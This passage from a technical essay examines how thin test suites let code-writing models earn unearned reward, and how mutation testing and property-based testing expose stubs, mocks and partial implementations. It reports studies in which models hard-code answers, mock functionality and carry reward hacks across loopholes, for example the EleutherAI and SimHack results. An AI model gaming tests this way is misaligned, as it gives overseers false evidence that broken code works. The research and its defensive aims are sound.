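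One of their filters required each problem's official solution to pass all of its tests, which can't catch a suite that is too lenient. Another removed problems with fewer than five tests, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Open, Compact Code Generator*. *Open-source AI matches coding abilities of proprietary models* explains that this was meant to keep models from learning to game simple tests. The minimum is easy to enforce, but a suite of five tests that all use valid signatures would meet it and still accept `return True`.

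Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* explains that, for problems with many tests, the reward used a sample of the 15 hardest, judged by the complexity of their inputs. Programs had to pass all of them because the team thought partial rewards would invite reward hacking. Complex inputs are good at catching slow or sloppy algorithms. But a forged signature is no more complex than a genuine one, so this sampling could leave out the test that would catch a stub that accepts every signature.

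DeepCoder's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, rose from 53.0% to 60.6%. The filters' contribution to this gain can't be isolated, because the team also changed the training algorithm, selected problems by difficulty and gradually lengthened the text the model could work with. The project is good evidence that experienced developers consider thin tests harmful, but it provides little evidence of how much harm they do.

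The Qwen team came closer to a controlled comparison in *The Verification Horizon*. It built a judge, a language model that could explore each project and run commands, to check whether each task's instructions were clear and whether its tests matched them. Given worked examples and the reference solution, the judge scored an F1 of 81 against human labels on whether the tests matched, compared with 91 on clarity. The team then trained a model with and without the tasks that the judge had rejected. The model trained without them did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software projects, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

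This comparison tests the filter as a whole. The rejected tasks included some with instructions only a few words long and some whose tests checked unrelated features or expected a typo in the output. Many of these would reject correct code, which is the opposite of the problem with thin tests. Low-quality tasks were also especially common among those that no attempt had solved, so dropping them saved effort that would have taught the model nothing. The improvement could have come entirely from these effects rather than from removing thin tests.

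The Qwen team also measured partial implementations more directly. A review of a model's attempts on training tasks flagged 30% of them for overfitting to the visible tests. Those attempts earned the reward less often than attempts overall (51.6% against 60.0%), although difficult tasks may provoke more overfitting and also have lower pass rates. The figures don't show how many of the overfitted programs that passed were wrong, which by the argument above determines what training will reinforce.

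### Adding tests and keeping everything else

The most direct way to measure the effect of thin tests is to train the same model twice, once with extra tests. Chambon and colleagues did something similar in preparation for their work on speed. They took 12,275 contest problems from a DeepMind collection, each with solutions that people had submitted and judges had marked right or wrong. They reran these solutions on the original tests and found false positives.

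For each problem, Chambon and colleagues had a language model write ten programs that generate inputs, and took 15 candidate tests from each program. The new inputs had no official answers, so they ran the human solutions on them and kept a test only if the outputs agreed. This helps exclude tests that reject correct code, for example on problems with several valid answers. When a supposedly correct solution still fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may have had the wrong label, or the problem may be unsuitable. They therefore filtered tests, solutions and problems, and accepted that they would lose good data. They added 430,215 correctness tests and ended up with 2,723 problems, about 22% of the original number.

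They then trained CWM, a 32-billion-parameter Meta model, once with standard correctness rewards and once with the additional correctness tests. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems each version solved in one attempt.

| Training | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 56.4% | 98.3% | 67.7% | 29.8% |
| With more correctness tests | 55.3% | 98.1% | 68.1% | 27.3% |

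The extra tests made no clear difference. The overall drop of 1.1 points is small enough to be chance, and Chambon and colleagues doubt the significance of even larger drops on this benchmark. This training run isolates test quality better than the others described here, and it doesn't support the idea that more tests reliably produce a better model.

This comparison is limited evidence. The cleaning had removed problems where many wrong solutions passed, so if both versions trained on the cleaned problems, the worst test suites were already gone. Stubs also rarely pass the tests for contest problems, which compare exact outputs on varied inputs. The scores measure how often the models solve new problems, not how much of the code that passed in training was wrong. That amount could have fallen without changing the scores.

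### Watching wrong code grow

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, measured wrong code that passed its checks during training. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of loophole, each with its own exploitable verifier. A separate "secure" verifier checked the same programs. The exploitable verifier's reward minus the secure verifier's reward is the amount the model hadn't earned.

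Researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and expected reward hacking to emerge. It barely did unless they told the models to look for hacks. In one reported run, the unearned reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself.

The selection argument predicts slow growth when wrong passing code starts out rare, so the slow growth in this run is not evidence against it. In the worked example with 5% correct code and a 1% stub, the stub also gains about one percentage point for every five that correct code gains. The match is a coincidence, since nobody chose the example to fit that run, and it does not confirm the argument.

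Much of the unearned reward came from honest attempts with bugs, which passed because some verifiers had too few tests. EleutherAI says this accounted for many of the apparent hacks in the run, and that later versions of the problems have fewer such cases. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, did well on the inadequate-tests loophole because its honest code often missed edge cases. It produced these partial implementations without having to learn them, unlike the deliberate tricks. This suggests that with a thin suite, careless code is at least as large a source of false rewards as stubs are, particularly for weaker models.

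EleutherAI's design measures unearned reward well. But the verifiers differ in many ways besides the number of tests, and the hints the researchers put in the problem descriptions make some loopholes easier to find than they would be in practice.

The group also tested whether hacking spreads from one kind of loophole to another, which the worked example leaves out because it treats each task separately. They fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the 13 others. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited about 35% of the new loopholes. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, and Qwen fewer than 5%. One of the new loopholes involved replacing functionality with a mock, which both models did successfully only after the fine-tuning.

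In a model like GPT-OSS, a thin test suite on one task could therefore encourage stubs and mocks on other tasks with equally thin suites, even if the model had seldom written them there before. However, these examples came from fine-tuning on finished hacks rather than from rewards, so they show that the habit can spread, but not that reinforcement learning on thin tests would spread it.

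## How does mutation testing expose such code?

Mutation testing checks a test suite by breaking correct code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. Inozemtseva and Holmes used it to score existing suites written by people. It can also show, before a model writes any code, which wrong programs would pass a suite.

Mutation testing starts from an implementation that passes every test. A tool or a person makes many copies, called mutants, each with one deliberate change, and runs the suite on each copy. A mutant is detected, or "killed", if at least one test fails, and survives if every test passes. The mutation score is the number of detected mutants divided by the number that change the code's behaviour. The survivors are often more useful than the score, because each one is a specific wrong program that passes every test.

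### Six faults in `verify`

The table shows six mutants of the reference `verify` and what happens as the suite grows. The first suite has only the original test, that `verify` accepts a valid sha256 signature. The next adds the test from the section on placeholders that alters the last character of a valid signature. The last adds this test:

```python
def test_accepts_valid_sha512_signature():
    key, message = b"secret", b"pay Ann 10"
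    signature = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha512").hexdigest()
    assert signing.verify(message, signature, key, "sha512")
```

| Mutant | Changed code | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always True | `return True` | Survives | Detected | Detected |
| Always False | `return False` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Algorithm fixed | `digestmod="sha256"` | Survives | Survives | Detected |
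| Only 8 characters compared | `compare_digest(expected[:8], signature[:8])` | Survives | Detected | Detected |
| Message replaced | `hmac.new(key, b"", ...)` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Result negated | `return not hmac.compare_digest(...)` | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| **Mutation score** | | **3 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

One test already gives 100% coverage, so the surviving mutants are the only reason to write the other two. "Always True" is the placeholder from the first section, and "algorithm fixed" is the partial implementation.

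If the second test altered the first character instead of the last, the mutant that compares eight characters would reject the forgery and survive, so the two tests would detect only four mutants.

A perfect score still doesn't prove that the suite is complete. This function passes all three tests:

```python
def verify(message, signature, key, algorithm="sha256"):
    expected = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod=algorithm).hexdigest()
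    return expected[-1:] == signature[-1:]
```

The check compares only the last character, so a random guess gets past it one time in 16. The mutation score could not reveal this fault because it covers only the faults that somebody thought to introduce, and none of the six mutants had this one.

### Mutants that no test can detect

Swapping the two arguments of `compare_digest` produces an equivalent mutant, which is one that behaves exactly like the original. Equivalent mutants lower the score of even a perfect suite. Adding two of them to the six mutants above would give the three-test suite a score of 6 out of 8, or 75%, until someone removed them.

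No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so people use shortcuts. Inozemtseva and Holmes counted every mutant that survived the full suite as equivalent to the original program. With a thin suite, this shortcut would badly inflate the score. For the one-test suite for `verify`, it would exclude all three survivors, including `return True`, and give a score of 3 out of 3.

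Language models now write many of the mutants, and they can produce equivalent ones by accident. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an example from the plotting library matplotlib. A model described in detail the fault it was supposed to have introduced, but its code differed from the correct fix only by a missing comment. To filter out such cases, Yu, Cao and colleagues have three models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent. The filter matched human labels on 98 of 100 mutants.

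### Mutate the reference, not the submission

Mutation tools usually mutate whatever code is in the project. If that code is a stub, a weak test suite can get a perfect score. In `return True`, the only thing to change is `True`. Changing it to `False` makes the one-test suite fail, so the suite detects the only mutant and scores 100%. The same suite scores 50% on the reference implementation.

A partial implementation distorts the score in the same way. The sha256-only `verify` already contains one of the six faults, a hard-coded algorithm, so only the other five can be introduced. The two-test suite detects all five, for a score of 5 out of 5, but it scores 5 out of 6 on the complete code.

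This matters most when an agent writes both the code and the tests. If its reward were the mutation score on its own code, leaving out a feature would also remove that feature's mutants. Mutation testing therefore needs a trusted implementation, which many real tasks lack.

Mocks also hide code from mutation testing. The mocked test in the first section replaces `signing.verify` before calling it, so all six mutants survive. The test that mocks only `hmac.compare_digest` detects two of the six, "always False", which skips the mocked call, and "result negated", which inverts the call's result.

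The legitimate test of the web handler also scores 0 out of 6, but it fails if someone negates the handler's own `if` condition. So a score of zero indicates a weak test only if the mutated code is the code that the test was supposed to check.

### Replacing the whole body

Extreme mutation skips the small faults and replaces a function's entire body with a default value: True or False for a yes-or-no function, 0 or 1 for a number, an empty list for a list. If the suite still passes, it would also pass with a stub. The first two rows of the table above are extreme mutants.

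Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, applied the idea to open-source Java projects. They called a method "pseudo-tested" if the tests run it but none fails when its body is removed. They considered the proportion of such methods acceptable for unit tests but not for system tests, which run large parts of a program at once. Vera-Pérez and colleagues (2018) repeated the work on more than 28,000 methods in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*. They found pseudo-tested methods in every project, even those with high coverage, and concluded that developers would not think most of them worth the effort of extra tests.

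That judgement makes sense for a team maintaining its own code, because nobody on the team will replace a working method with an empty one. It doesn't apply to a test suite used as a reward.

The strict definition is also too narrow for training tasks. It counts a yes-or-no method as pseudo-tested only if the tests pass with both `return True` and `return False`. The one-test suite detects `return False`, so `verify` is not pseudo-tested by that definition, even though the suite passes a version that accepts every forgery. A model needs only one default value that works, so the check for a training task should be whether any default passes.

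Extreme mutation shows directly whether a test suite would catch a stub, but it reveals little about partial implementations. It would report no problem with the two-test suite, even though the sha256-only version would still pass. Ma and colleagues' check in *Building to the Test* replaced a library's features with code that does nothing, and it has the same strength and limit.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, apply one such placeholder to tests that a model writes for itself. They trained small Qwen models on LeetCode problems whose prompts mentioned a function called `run_tests()` without showing it. A model could define its own version, and the reward paid out if either the official tests or the model's own tests passed. Deng and colleagues call a model's `run_tests()` harmful if any of these holds:

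- it passes a placeholder solution, `return 0`;
- it rejects the reference solution;
- it is strictly weaker than the official suite.

The rule is used to label attempts and doesn't affect the training reward. An attempt with a harmful `run_tests()` counts as a hack even if its code is correct, because the weak tests are taken as a sign of intent. That seems too strong, since an honest programmer who tests an error counter on a clean log also writes a test that `return 0` passes.

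Trying only one placeholder can also miss a stub that the suite accepts. Python treats 0 as false, so the one-test suite for `verify` rejects `return 0` but accepts `return True`. The rule would catch that suite only through its third condition, and only if the official suite contained a forged signature. Trying a few defaults that suit the function's return type would be safer.

### Two assumptions from 1978

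Ordinary mutation testing makes tiny changes, such as turning `<` into `<=`. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) gave the classic justification in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. They assumed that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so most real faults are small. They also proposed the coupling effect, that tests sensitive enough to detect all small faults will also detect most large ones.

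The assumption that programmers write nearly correct code fails for a model that writes stubs. A signature checker that consists only of `return True` is far from correct. A result from Deng and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning can push a model further in this direction. In their second set of tasks, the prompt showed example tests, and passing them was enough to earn the reward. At first, most attempts that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate as training went on. For a task that asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, one program they show returns fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

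Under the coupling effect, a test suite built to catch small faults would also catch stubs. For `verify`, whether this holds depends on which small faults are used. Suppose there are only three: hard-coding the algorithm, replacing the message and negating the result. Two tests, one with a valid sha256 signature and one with a valid sha512 signature, detect all three. The suite scores 100%, but a stub containing only `return True` also passes it, because both tests expect `True`.

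A mutant that compares only eight characters of the signature still accepts every valid signature, so only a test with a forgery that the function must reject can detect it. Any such test also catches `return True`. The coupling effect works here only if the mutants include one that accepts signatures it should reject.

Mutation testing exposes stubs more dependably in functions that can return many different values. Detecting a handful of arithmetic faults usually requires tests with several different expected answers, and a stub that returns a constant can't pass them all. The method is less dependable for yes-or-no functions, which include a lot of security code, such as permission checks, validators and signature checkers.

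Adding the extreme mutants addresses this problem directly and takes one or two extra runs per function. Partial implementations are harder to expose because there is no standard list of features that a model might leave out, so someone has to think of them.

### Plausible wrong patches for SWE-bench

Two 2026 projects use language models to do this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue includes the developers' fix (the reference solution) and the tests that came with it.

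In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues first have GPT-5 write extra tests for each task. The model then loosens any test that depends on details of the developers' fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines the fix affects within the same function or class, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test reaches.

A model with shell access writes up to two mutants per task, which are wrong patches that still pass all the original tests. In one task, for example, a file reader must treat the word "NO" as missing data whatever its capitalisation. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the original tests never try "No". For every wrong patch that passes the current suite, a model writes a test that rejects the patch and passes on the reference. Equivalent mutants, which are variants that are still correct, reveal tests that are too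 strict. If one fails a test, a model loosens that test.

Yu and colleagues then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the 30 best agents on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously accepted patch failed.

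Of 100 rejected patches examined, 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete, and most of the rest mishandled types or boundary values. In one incomplete patch, the agent updated one way of constructing an object and missed the others. The thin test suites mostly let through mistakes and partial implementations. None of the categories describes a stub, which is consistent with a benchmark where the agents were trying to fix real bugs.

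#### How many rejections are false alarms?

A new test can also reject a correct patch. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found such tests in 53 (10.6%). One task asked for a fix to a crash in the testing tool pytest, and the developers' fix happened to shorten some printed text to 42 characters. A generated test required that limit, although the issue never mentions it.

They corrected these tests by hand, and the 19.8% was measured after the correction. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches. The 10.6% may understate the problem for anyone using the method without a human check, because it divides by all 500 tasks, including those where the new tests rejected nothing. If the tests for all 53 had rejected some patch before the correction, those tasks would make up about a fifth of the tasks where the new tests had any effect.

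The mutants contributed moderately. The model's initial extra tests exposed a wrong patch in 190 tasks, coverage raised that to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Asking a good model for more tests therefore accounted for most of the total, but the mutants found 53 weak suites that the other two steps had missed.

#### A stricter filter

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, PROBE, with more mutants and a stricter filter. For each task, PROBE applies 32 standard kinds of small change to the functions that the developers' fix touched, with ten attempts for each kind. GPT-5-mini also writes ten larger variants per task.

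The standard changes left survivors in only 50 tasks, compared with 380 for the model's variants. Together they left survivors in 385 tasks, or 77% of the benchmark. Over half the surviving variants changed a condition, which suggests that the tests often leave one side of a branch untested.

The 77% probably overstates how many suites are weak, because some survivors may be equivalent to the developers' fix despite the filters. PROBE produced usable new tests for 211 tasks (42%), and the original suite for each of these tasks definitely accepted a variant that the new tests distinguish from the fix.

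PROBE keeps a new test only if it passes on the developers' fix and fails on at least one survivor. The test must also pass on rewritten versions of the fix that behave identically, for example with renamed variables or a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop, since it should check behavior rather than implementation. A model then screens out tests that still depend on the implementation. Of 1,316 candidate tests, 1,014 remained.

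These tests rejected 329 patches that had passed the original tests, lowering the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. One rejected patch changed how Django's `escape()` function formats text but did not update `urlize()`, which has to undo that formatting. The original test checked only `escape()`. PROBE's test ran both functions together and checked the final link.

Seven agents appear in both evaluations under the same original score:

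| Agent | Original tests | With SWE-ABS's tests | With PROBE's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| Harness AI | 74.8% | 60.4% | 67.8% |

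SWE-ABS removes about twice as much from each score. It used a stronger model and, after its correction, looser checks on whether a test is fair, so some of the difference could be extra wrong patches and some could be extra false alarms. The table can't separate them. (*TestJack* has compared its own verdicts with those of SWE-ABS, which belongs with the audits of single submissions.)

Li, Xu and colleagues read 66 of the 329 patches their method rejected and judged all 66 invalid, though they mention one ambiguous rejection elsewhere in the paper. Even if all 66 rejections were correct, the true rate of false alarms could be about 4%. Like Yu and colleagues, they were also judging the output of their own method.

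Li, Xu and colleagues also ran UTBoost, an earlier system that looks for weak tests by comparing agents' patches instead of mutating the developers' fix. UTBoost rejected 129 patches from the same ten agents, but only 14 of them were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. Neither set of tests is likely to be exhaustive, because the overlap would be much larger if either method caught nearly all the faulty patches.

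PROBE's mutants also provide little evidence about stubs. Its prompt instructs the model to avoid "trivial bypass patterns (e.g., unconditional returns)" because PROBE looks for mistakes that a developer might make. One of the standard changes replaces a return value with None, and it accounted for 7 of the 209 standard mutants that survived. That suggests stubs would pass few of these suites, but nobody systematically tried other default values.

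### Training models to write better tests

Both systems use mutants to repair existing tests. A mutation score can also be the reward for a model that writes tests. The model's tests are then scored on whether they catch faulty code, which reverses the usual practice of using tests to score a model's code.

In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. The model writes one test at a time, and each test earns a reward for detecting mutants that all earlier tests missed. A test that detects nothing new incurs a penalty that grows with the length of the suite. Adding more tests with valid sha256 signatures to the `verify` suite would therefore lower the model's reward. A test that fails on the original code also incurs a penalty and ends the attempt.

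One example concerns a function that decides whether rotating a list can sort it. The mutant's loop starts at 2 instead of 1, so it never tries rotating by one place. CodeRM-8B, a test-writing model, wrote longer lists that the mutant still handled correctly. The trained model wrote `[2, 1]`, which the mutant gets wrong because sorting it requires rotating by one place.

On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems, the trained model detected 74.0% of mutants with 6.1 tests on average. CodeRM-8B, the model Zhu and colleagues started training from, detected 45.5% with 7.6 tests. Removing the rule that only new detections count lowered the detection rate to 65.1%, and removing the penalty more than doubled the length of the suites.

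They also measured whether the tests could pick a correct program from ten attempts by another model, which is closer to how a training reward would use them. The trained model's tests picked a correct program for 48.8% of the problems, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B's, a lead of five problems. With twenty attempts, the figures were 62.8% and 61.6%, a lead of two problems. A gain of 28.5 points in mutation score therefore brought very little improvement in telling right programs from wrong ones, which is the ability that matters here.

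Part of the explanation may be that many of the tests were wrong. About a quarter of the trained model's tests failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct code.

The choice of mutants could also explain some of it. Zhu and colleagues make six kinds of change: to arithmetic, comparisons, logical operators, assignments, constants and unary operators such as a minus sign. None replaces a whole function body. The reference `verify` has no arithmetic or comparison operators, so little can be changed except the default name "sha256". Replacing it with a name that doesn't exist makes the original test crash. The one-test suite could therefore get a perfect score from this set of mutants while accepting `return True`.

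Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, train a model to write the whole test suite at once. The mutation score makes up 80% of the basic reward, and the share of tests that pass on the reference solution makes up the other 20%. Coverage has no weight. The training compares eight suites for the same function and gives a suite a bonus if none of the others detects more mutants without using more tests, or the same number of mutants with fewer tests. The text of each test also gets its own credit, based on the mutants that the test was the first to detect.

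On the UnLeakedTestBench benchmark, with a limit of five tests, Huang and colleagues' model detected 49.9% of mutants using 2.6 tests on average. MIST-RL's method detected 31.3% using 4.7. Huang and colleagues' model has 4 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter model without this training detected only 30.5%, so the reward seems to matter more than size. They also report the best scores on four other benchmarks.

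They also examined 100 functions to find how many tests each needed before extra ones stopped helping. The median was three and the range was one to fourteen, and neither a function's length nor its number of paths predicted how many it needed. A fixed minimum such as DeepCoder's five tests per problem is therefore more than some functions need and far too few for others.

About half the mutants still survived the 4-billion-parameter model's suites, though some of those may be equivalent to the original code. Neither project trained a coding model on the resulting tests, so the evidence that such tests make a better reward is indirect.

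### What it costs

In its simplest form, mutation testing runs the whole suite once per mutant, so a project with 2,000 mutants and a one-minute suite would need about 33 hours on one machine. Tools can shorten this by running only the tests that reach the changed line and stopping at the first failure. Extreme mutation needs only a couple of runs per function, so a project with 100 functions would take a little over three hours with the same suite.

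PROBE makes up to 330 variants per task, or 165,000 across the benchmark, before it writes any tests. The actual number is lower because many of the standard changes don't apply to a given function.

Yu and colleagues put the cost of SWE-ABS at $2.50 and 18.5 minutes per task, or $1,250 for all 500. The cost per task where the new tests rejected something is $4.98, compared with $80 for UTBoost. At $2.50 each, strengthening 24,000 training tasks, the number DeepCoder kept, would cost about $60,000. That is small next to the cost of training a large model. A developer pays it once per task, because the training run afterwards only has to execute a few more tests.

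Human inspection is the expensive part. The $2.50 covers only computation, not the inspection that found the 53 tasks with unfair tests. Nobody is going to read the tests for 24,000 tasks that carefully. PROBE's automatic filter is one alternative, but it catches fewer wrong patches.

A script can check for stubs without a model or a person. For each task with a reference solution, it can replace the function's body with a return of None, True, False, 0 or an empty list, run the suite on each of the five versions, and drop the task if any version passes. The one-test suite for `verify` would fail this check in under a second.

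## What does property-based testing catch, and what does it miss?

The version of `verify` that compares only the last character of the signature passed a suite with a perfect mutation score. The tests all used the same key and message, and the one forged signature differed from the valid one only in its last character. A test that altered any other character instead would have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of writing it. In property-based testing, the test's author states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs to try to break it.

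### Rules, generators and shrinking

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the Haskell programming language. Hypothesis brought it to Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define what such a test tries to check:

```
for every x:  if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))
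```

Here f is the program, pre(x) means the program should accept x, and P is the property being tested. No test can try every x, so a generator draws a sample, and the test checks P on each sampled input and its output.

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate the method with a faulty sorting function much like this one:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

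def qsort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    return (qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]) + [p]
            + qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]))

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_qsort(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))  # in order
    assert Counter(xs) == Counter(ys)               # same elements
```

The function splits the list around its first element, `p`, but loses any other element equal to `p`. The `@given` line makes Hypothesis run the test on generated lists of integers, 100 by default. The last assertion fails on any list that contains a duplicate.

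The failing list might be long and full of large numbers. Hypothesis then looks for shorter lists and smaller numbers that still make the test fail, and reports the simplest failure it finds, which here would be `[0, 0]`. This step, called shrinking, makes the bug much easier to understand.

Without the last assertion, the function would pass, because a sorted list with elements missing is still in order. Together, the two assertions describe sorting completely, since only one list has the same elements in ascending order, but few functions have such a short, complete description.

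### Two rules for `verify`

A signature checker needs at least one rule about signatures it should accept and one about signatures it should reject:

```python
import hmac
import signing
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.binary(), st.binary(), st.sampled_from(["sha256", "sha512"]))
def test_accepts_valid_signature(key, message, algorithm):
    signature = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod=algorithm).hexdigest()
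    assert signing.verify(message, signature, key, algorithm)

@given(st.binary(), st.binary(), st.integers(0, 63), st.integers(1, 15))
def test_rejects_one_changed_character(key, message, position, shift):
    signature = hmac.new(key, message, digestmod="sha256").hexdigest()
    digit = format((int(signature[position], 16) + shift) % 16, "x")
    altered = signature[:position] + digit + signature[position + 1:]
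    assert not signing.verify(message, altered, key)
```

The rejection test replaces one of the 64 characters with a different one. `return True` fails on the first input. The version that compares only the last character passes only if the test alters that character all 100 times, which will never happen in practice. But an empty function passes the rejection test on every input, so the suite needs the acceptance test too. The acceptance test also catches the sha256-only version, as long as at least one input uses sha512.

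The table compares two other ways the rejection test could have drawn its signatures, as random ASCII text or as 64 random hex digits. Both tests require `verify` to reject every generated signature.

| Faulty version | Accepts valid signatures | Rejects random text | Rejects 64 random digits | Rejects one changed character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return True` | Passes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
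| Empty body | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Only checks for 64 characters | Caught | Almost always passes | Caught | Caught |
| Compares the last character | Passes | Sometimes caught | Almost always caught | Caught |
| Compares the first 8 characters | Passes | Passes | Almost always passes | Caught |
| sha256 only | Caught | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Random text is the easiest generator to write and the weakest. Hypothesis mostly generates short strings and almost never one of exactly 64 characters, so a stub that checks only the length rejects them and passes the test. Random hex digits of the right length catch that stub, but they match the first eight characters of the real signature only about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so they almost never catch a stub that checks only those characters. The best generator makes the smallest possible change to a valid signature, because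 a faulty check is most likely to fail there. All three tests state nearly the same rule, so the generator matters as much as the rule.

A careless choice of generator can make the reference solution fail and a stub pass. Hypothesis's plain `st.text()` draws from nearly all of Unicode, including the non-ASCII characters that make `compare_digest` raise an error, so a test that feeds such text to `verify` fails on the reference solution but passes on the stub that counts characters. The specification doesn't cover this case, so someone has to decide whether the generator is wrong to draw invalid input or the reference is wrong to crash on a bad signature that a stranger could send.

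A rule can also be false in a way that's hard to spot. HMAC pads short keys with zero bytes, so an empty key and a key of one zero byte produce the same signature. This breaks the rule "a signature made with a different key is rejected", and Hypothesis may well try that pair. The reference solution would then fail the test, even though it follows the HMAC standard. Drawing only keys of one fixed length avoids the problem.

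### Rare failures

Property-based tests can miss a partial implementation that fails only on inputs the generator rarely or never produces. A version of `verify` that reads only the first 1,000 bytes of the message still passes both tests, because Hypothesis rarely generates byte strings that long unless the test author asks for them. A version that supports sha256 and sha512 but mishandles sha384 also passes, because the author's list of algorithms doesn't include sha384.

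If a fault breaks the property on a fraction p of the generated inputs, and the inputs are independent, the chance that N inputs all miss the fault is (1 − p)^N. A fault that shows up on 1% of inputs escapes a 100-input test 37% of the time. One that shows up on 0.1% escapes 90% of the time, and it takes about 1,000 inputs to bring that down to 37%. The formula is only a rough guide for Hypothesis, which doesn't draw inputs independently and favours simple values such as 0 and the empty list.

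A property-based test usually catches more bugs than an ordinary unit test. Ravi and Coblenz (2025) found that across 40 Python projects, a property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, according to *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The difference held after controlling for coverage, though some of it presumably comes from running many inputs.

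### Rules that a trivial program obeys

Programmers keep returning to a few kinds of property. The prompt that Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, wrote for a property-writing agent lists the most useful ones, and most of them have a trivial implementation that satisfies them:

| Kind of property | Example | Trivial implementation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Decoding encoded data returns the original | Both functions return their input |
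| Invariant | A filtered list is no longer than the original | Return an empty list |
| Relation between two runs | sin(π − x) equals sin(x) | Return 0 |
| Agreement with a reference | A fast sort gives the same result as a slow, simple one | None, if the reference is right and the inputs vary |

The round trip is the most deceptive, because it looks like a demanding test of two functions at once:

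```python
def compress(data):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data

@given(st.binary())
def test_round_trip(data):
    assert decompress(compress(data)) == data
```

No input can break this rule, however many Hypothesis tries. Adding an assertion that 10,000 identical bytes compress to fewer than 10,000 would make the test much harder to pass without compressing anything. A size check alone is not enough either, since the truncated data in the wazero submission that *TestJack* rejected passed one but would have failed a round trip.

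The strongest kind of property checks that the result agrees with a reference, but this needs a second implementation that is correct. Naziri and colleagues sampled 500 properties written by an agent running Claude Opus 5 and had language models sort them. About 54% checked a condition on a single result, 21% related two runs, 19% compared the result with another implementation, and 3.5% were round trips. Another 1.5% checked only that the program didn't crash, a test that almost any stub passes.

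### Can language models write the properties?

Most studies of this question test existing software rather than code that agents submitted. In an early study, Vikram and colleagues (2023) gave models the documentation of 40 functions from Python libraries and graded the resulting properties partly by mutation score. With the best model and prompt, only about 41% of the tests ran without an error and passed on the library.

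Agents can run and repair their own tests, which should help. Maaz and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 search 100 Python packages for properties that the code or its documentation claims, and it produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed a random 50 from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be both real and worth reporting to the developers. Their initial, independent judgements agreed only modestly, so even experts find it hard to say whether a broken property is a bug.

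Property-based testing found one bug that behaves just like a stub. A function in an Amazon cloud tool should compute a different hash (a short fingerprint) for each input. For lists, it hashed the return value of a Python sorting method that always returns None, so every list got the same hash. A test that different inputs give different outputs exposed the bug. Another test, that `easter()` always returns a Sunday, failed for some years in the Julian calendar, but the maintainers said this was intended.

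Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, most written in languages other than Python, including the PostgreSQL database and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had already reported 44 of these bugs, and the developers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected 3 and not yet ruled on the rest. Only 24 reports concerned crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. In the other 156 cases the program gave a wrong result, which a test could detect only by checking a rule about the right answer.

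In one case, the agent tested cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. It wrote a 92-line model of the manual page and compared cronie with it. A job set to run every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, also appeared in the schedule at midnight on Monday.

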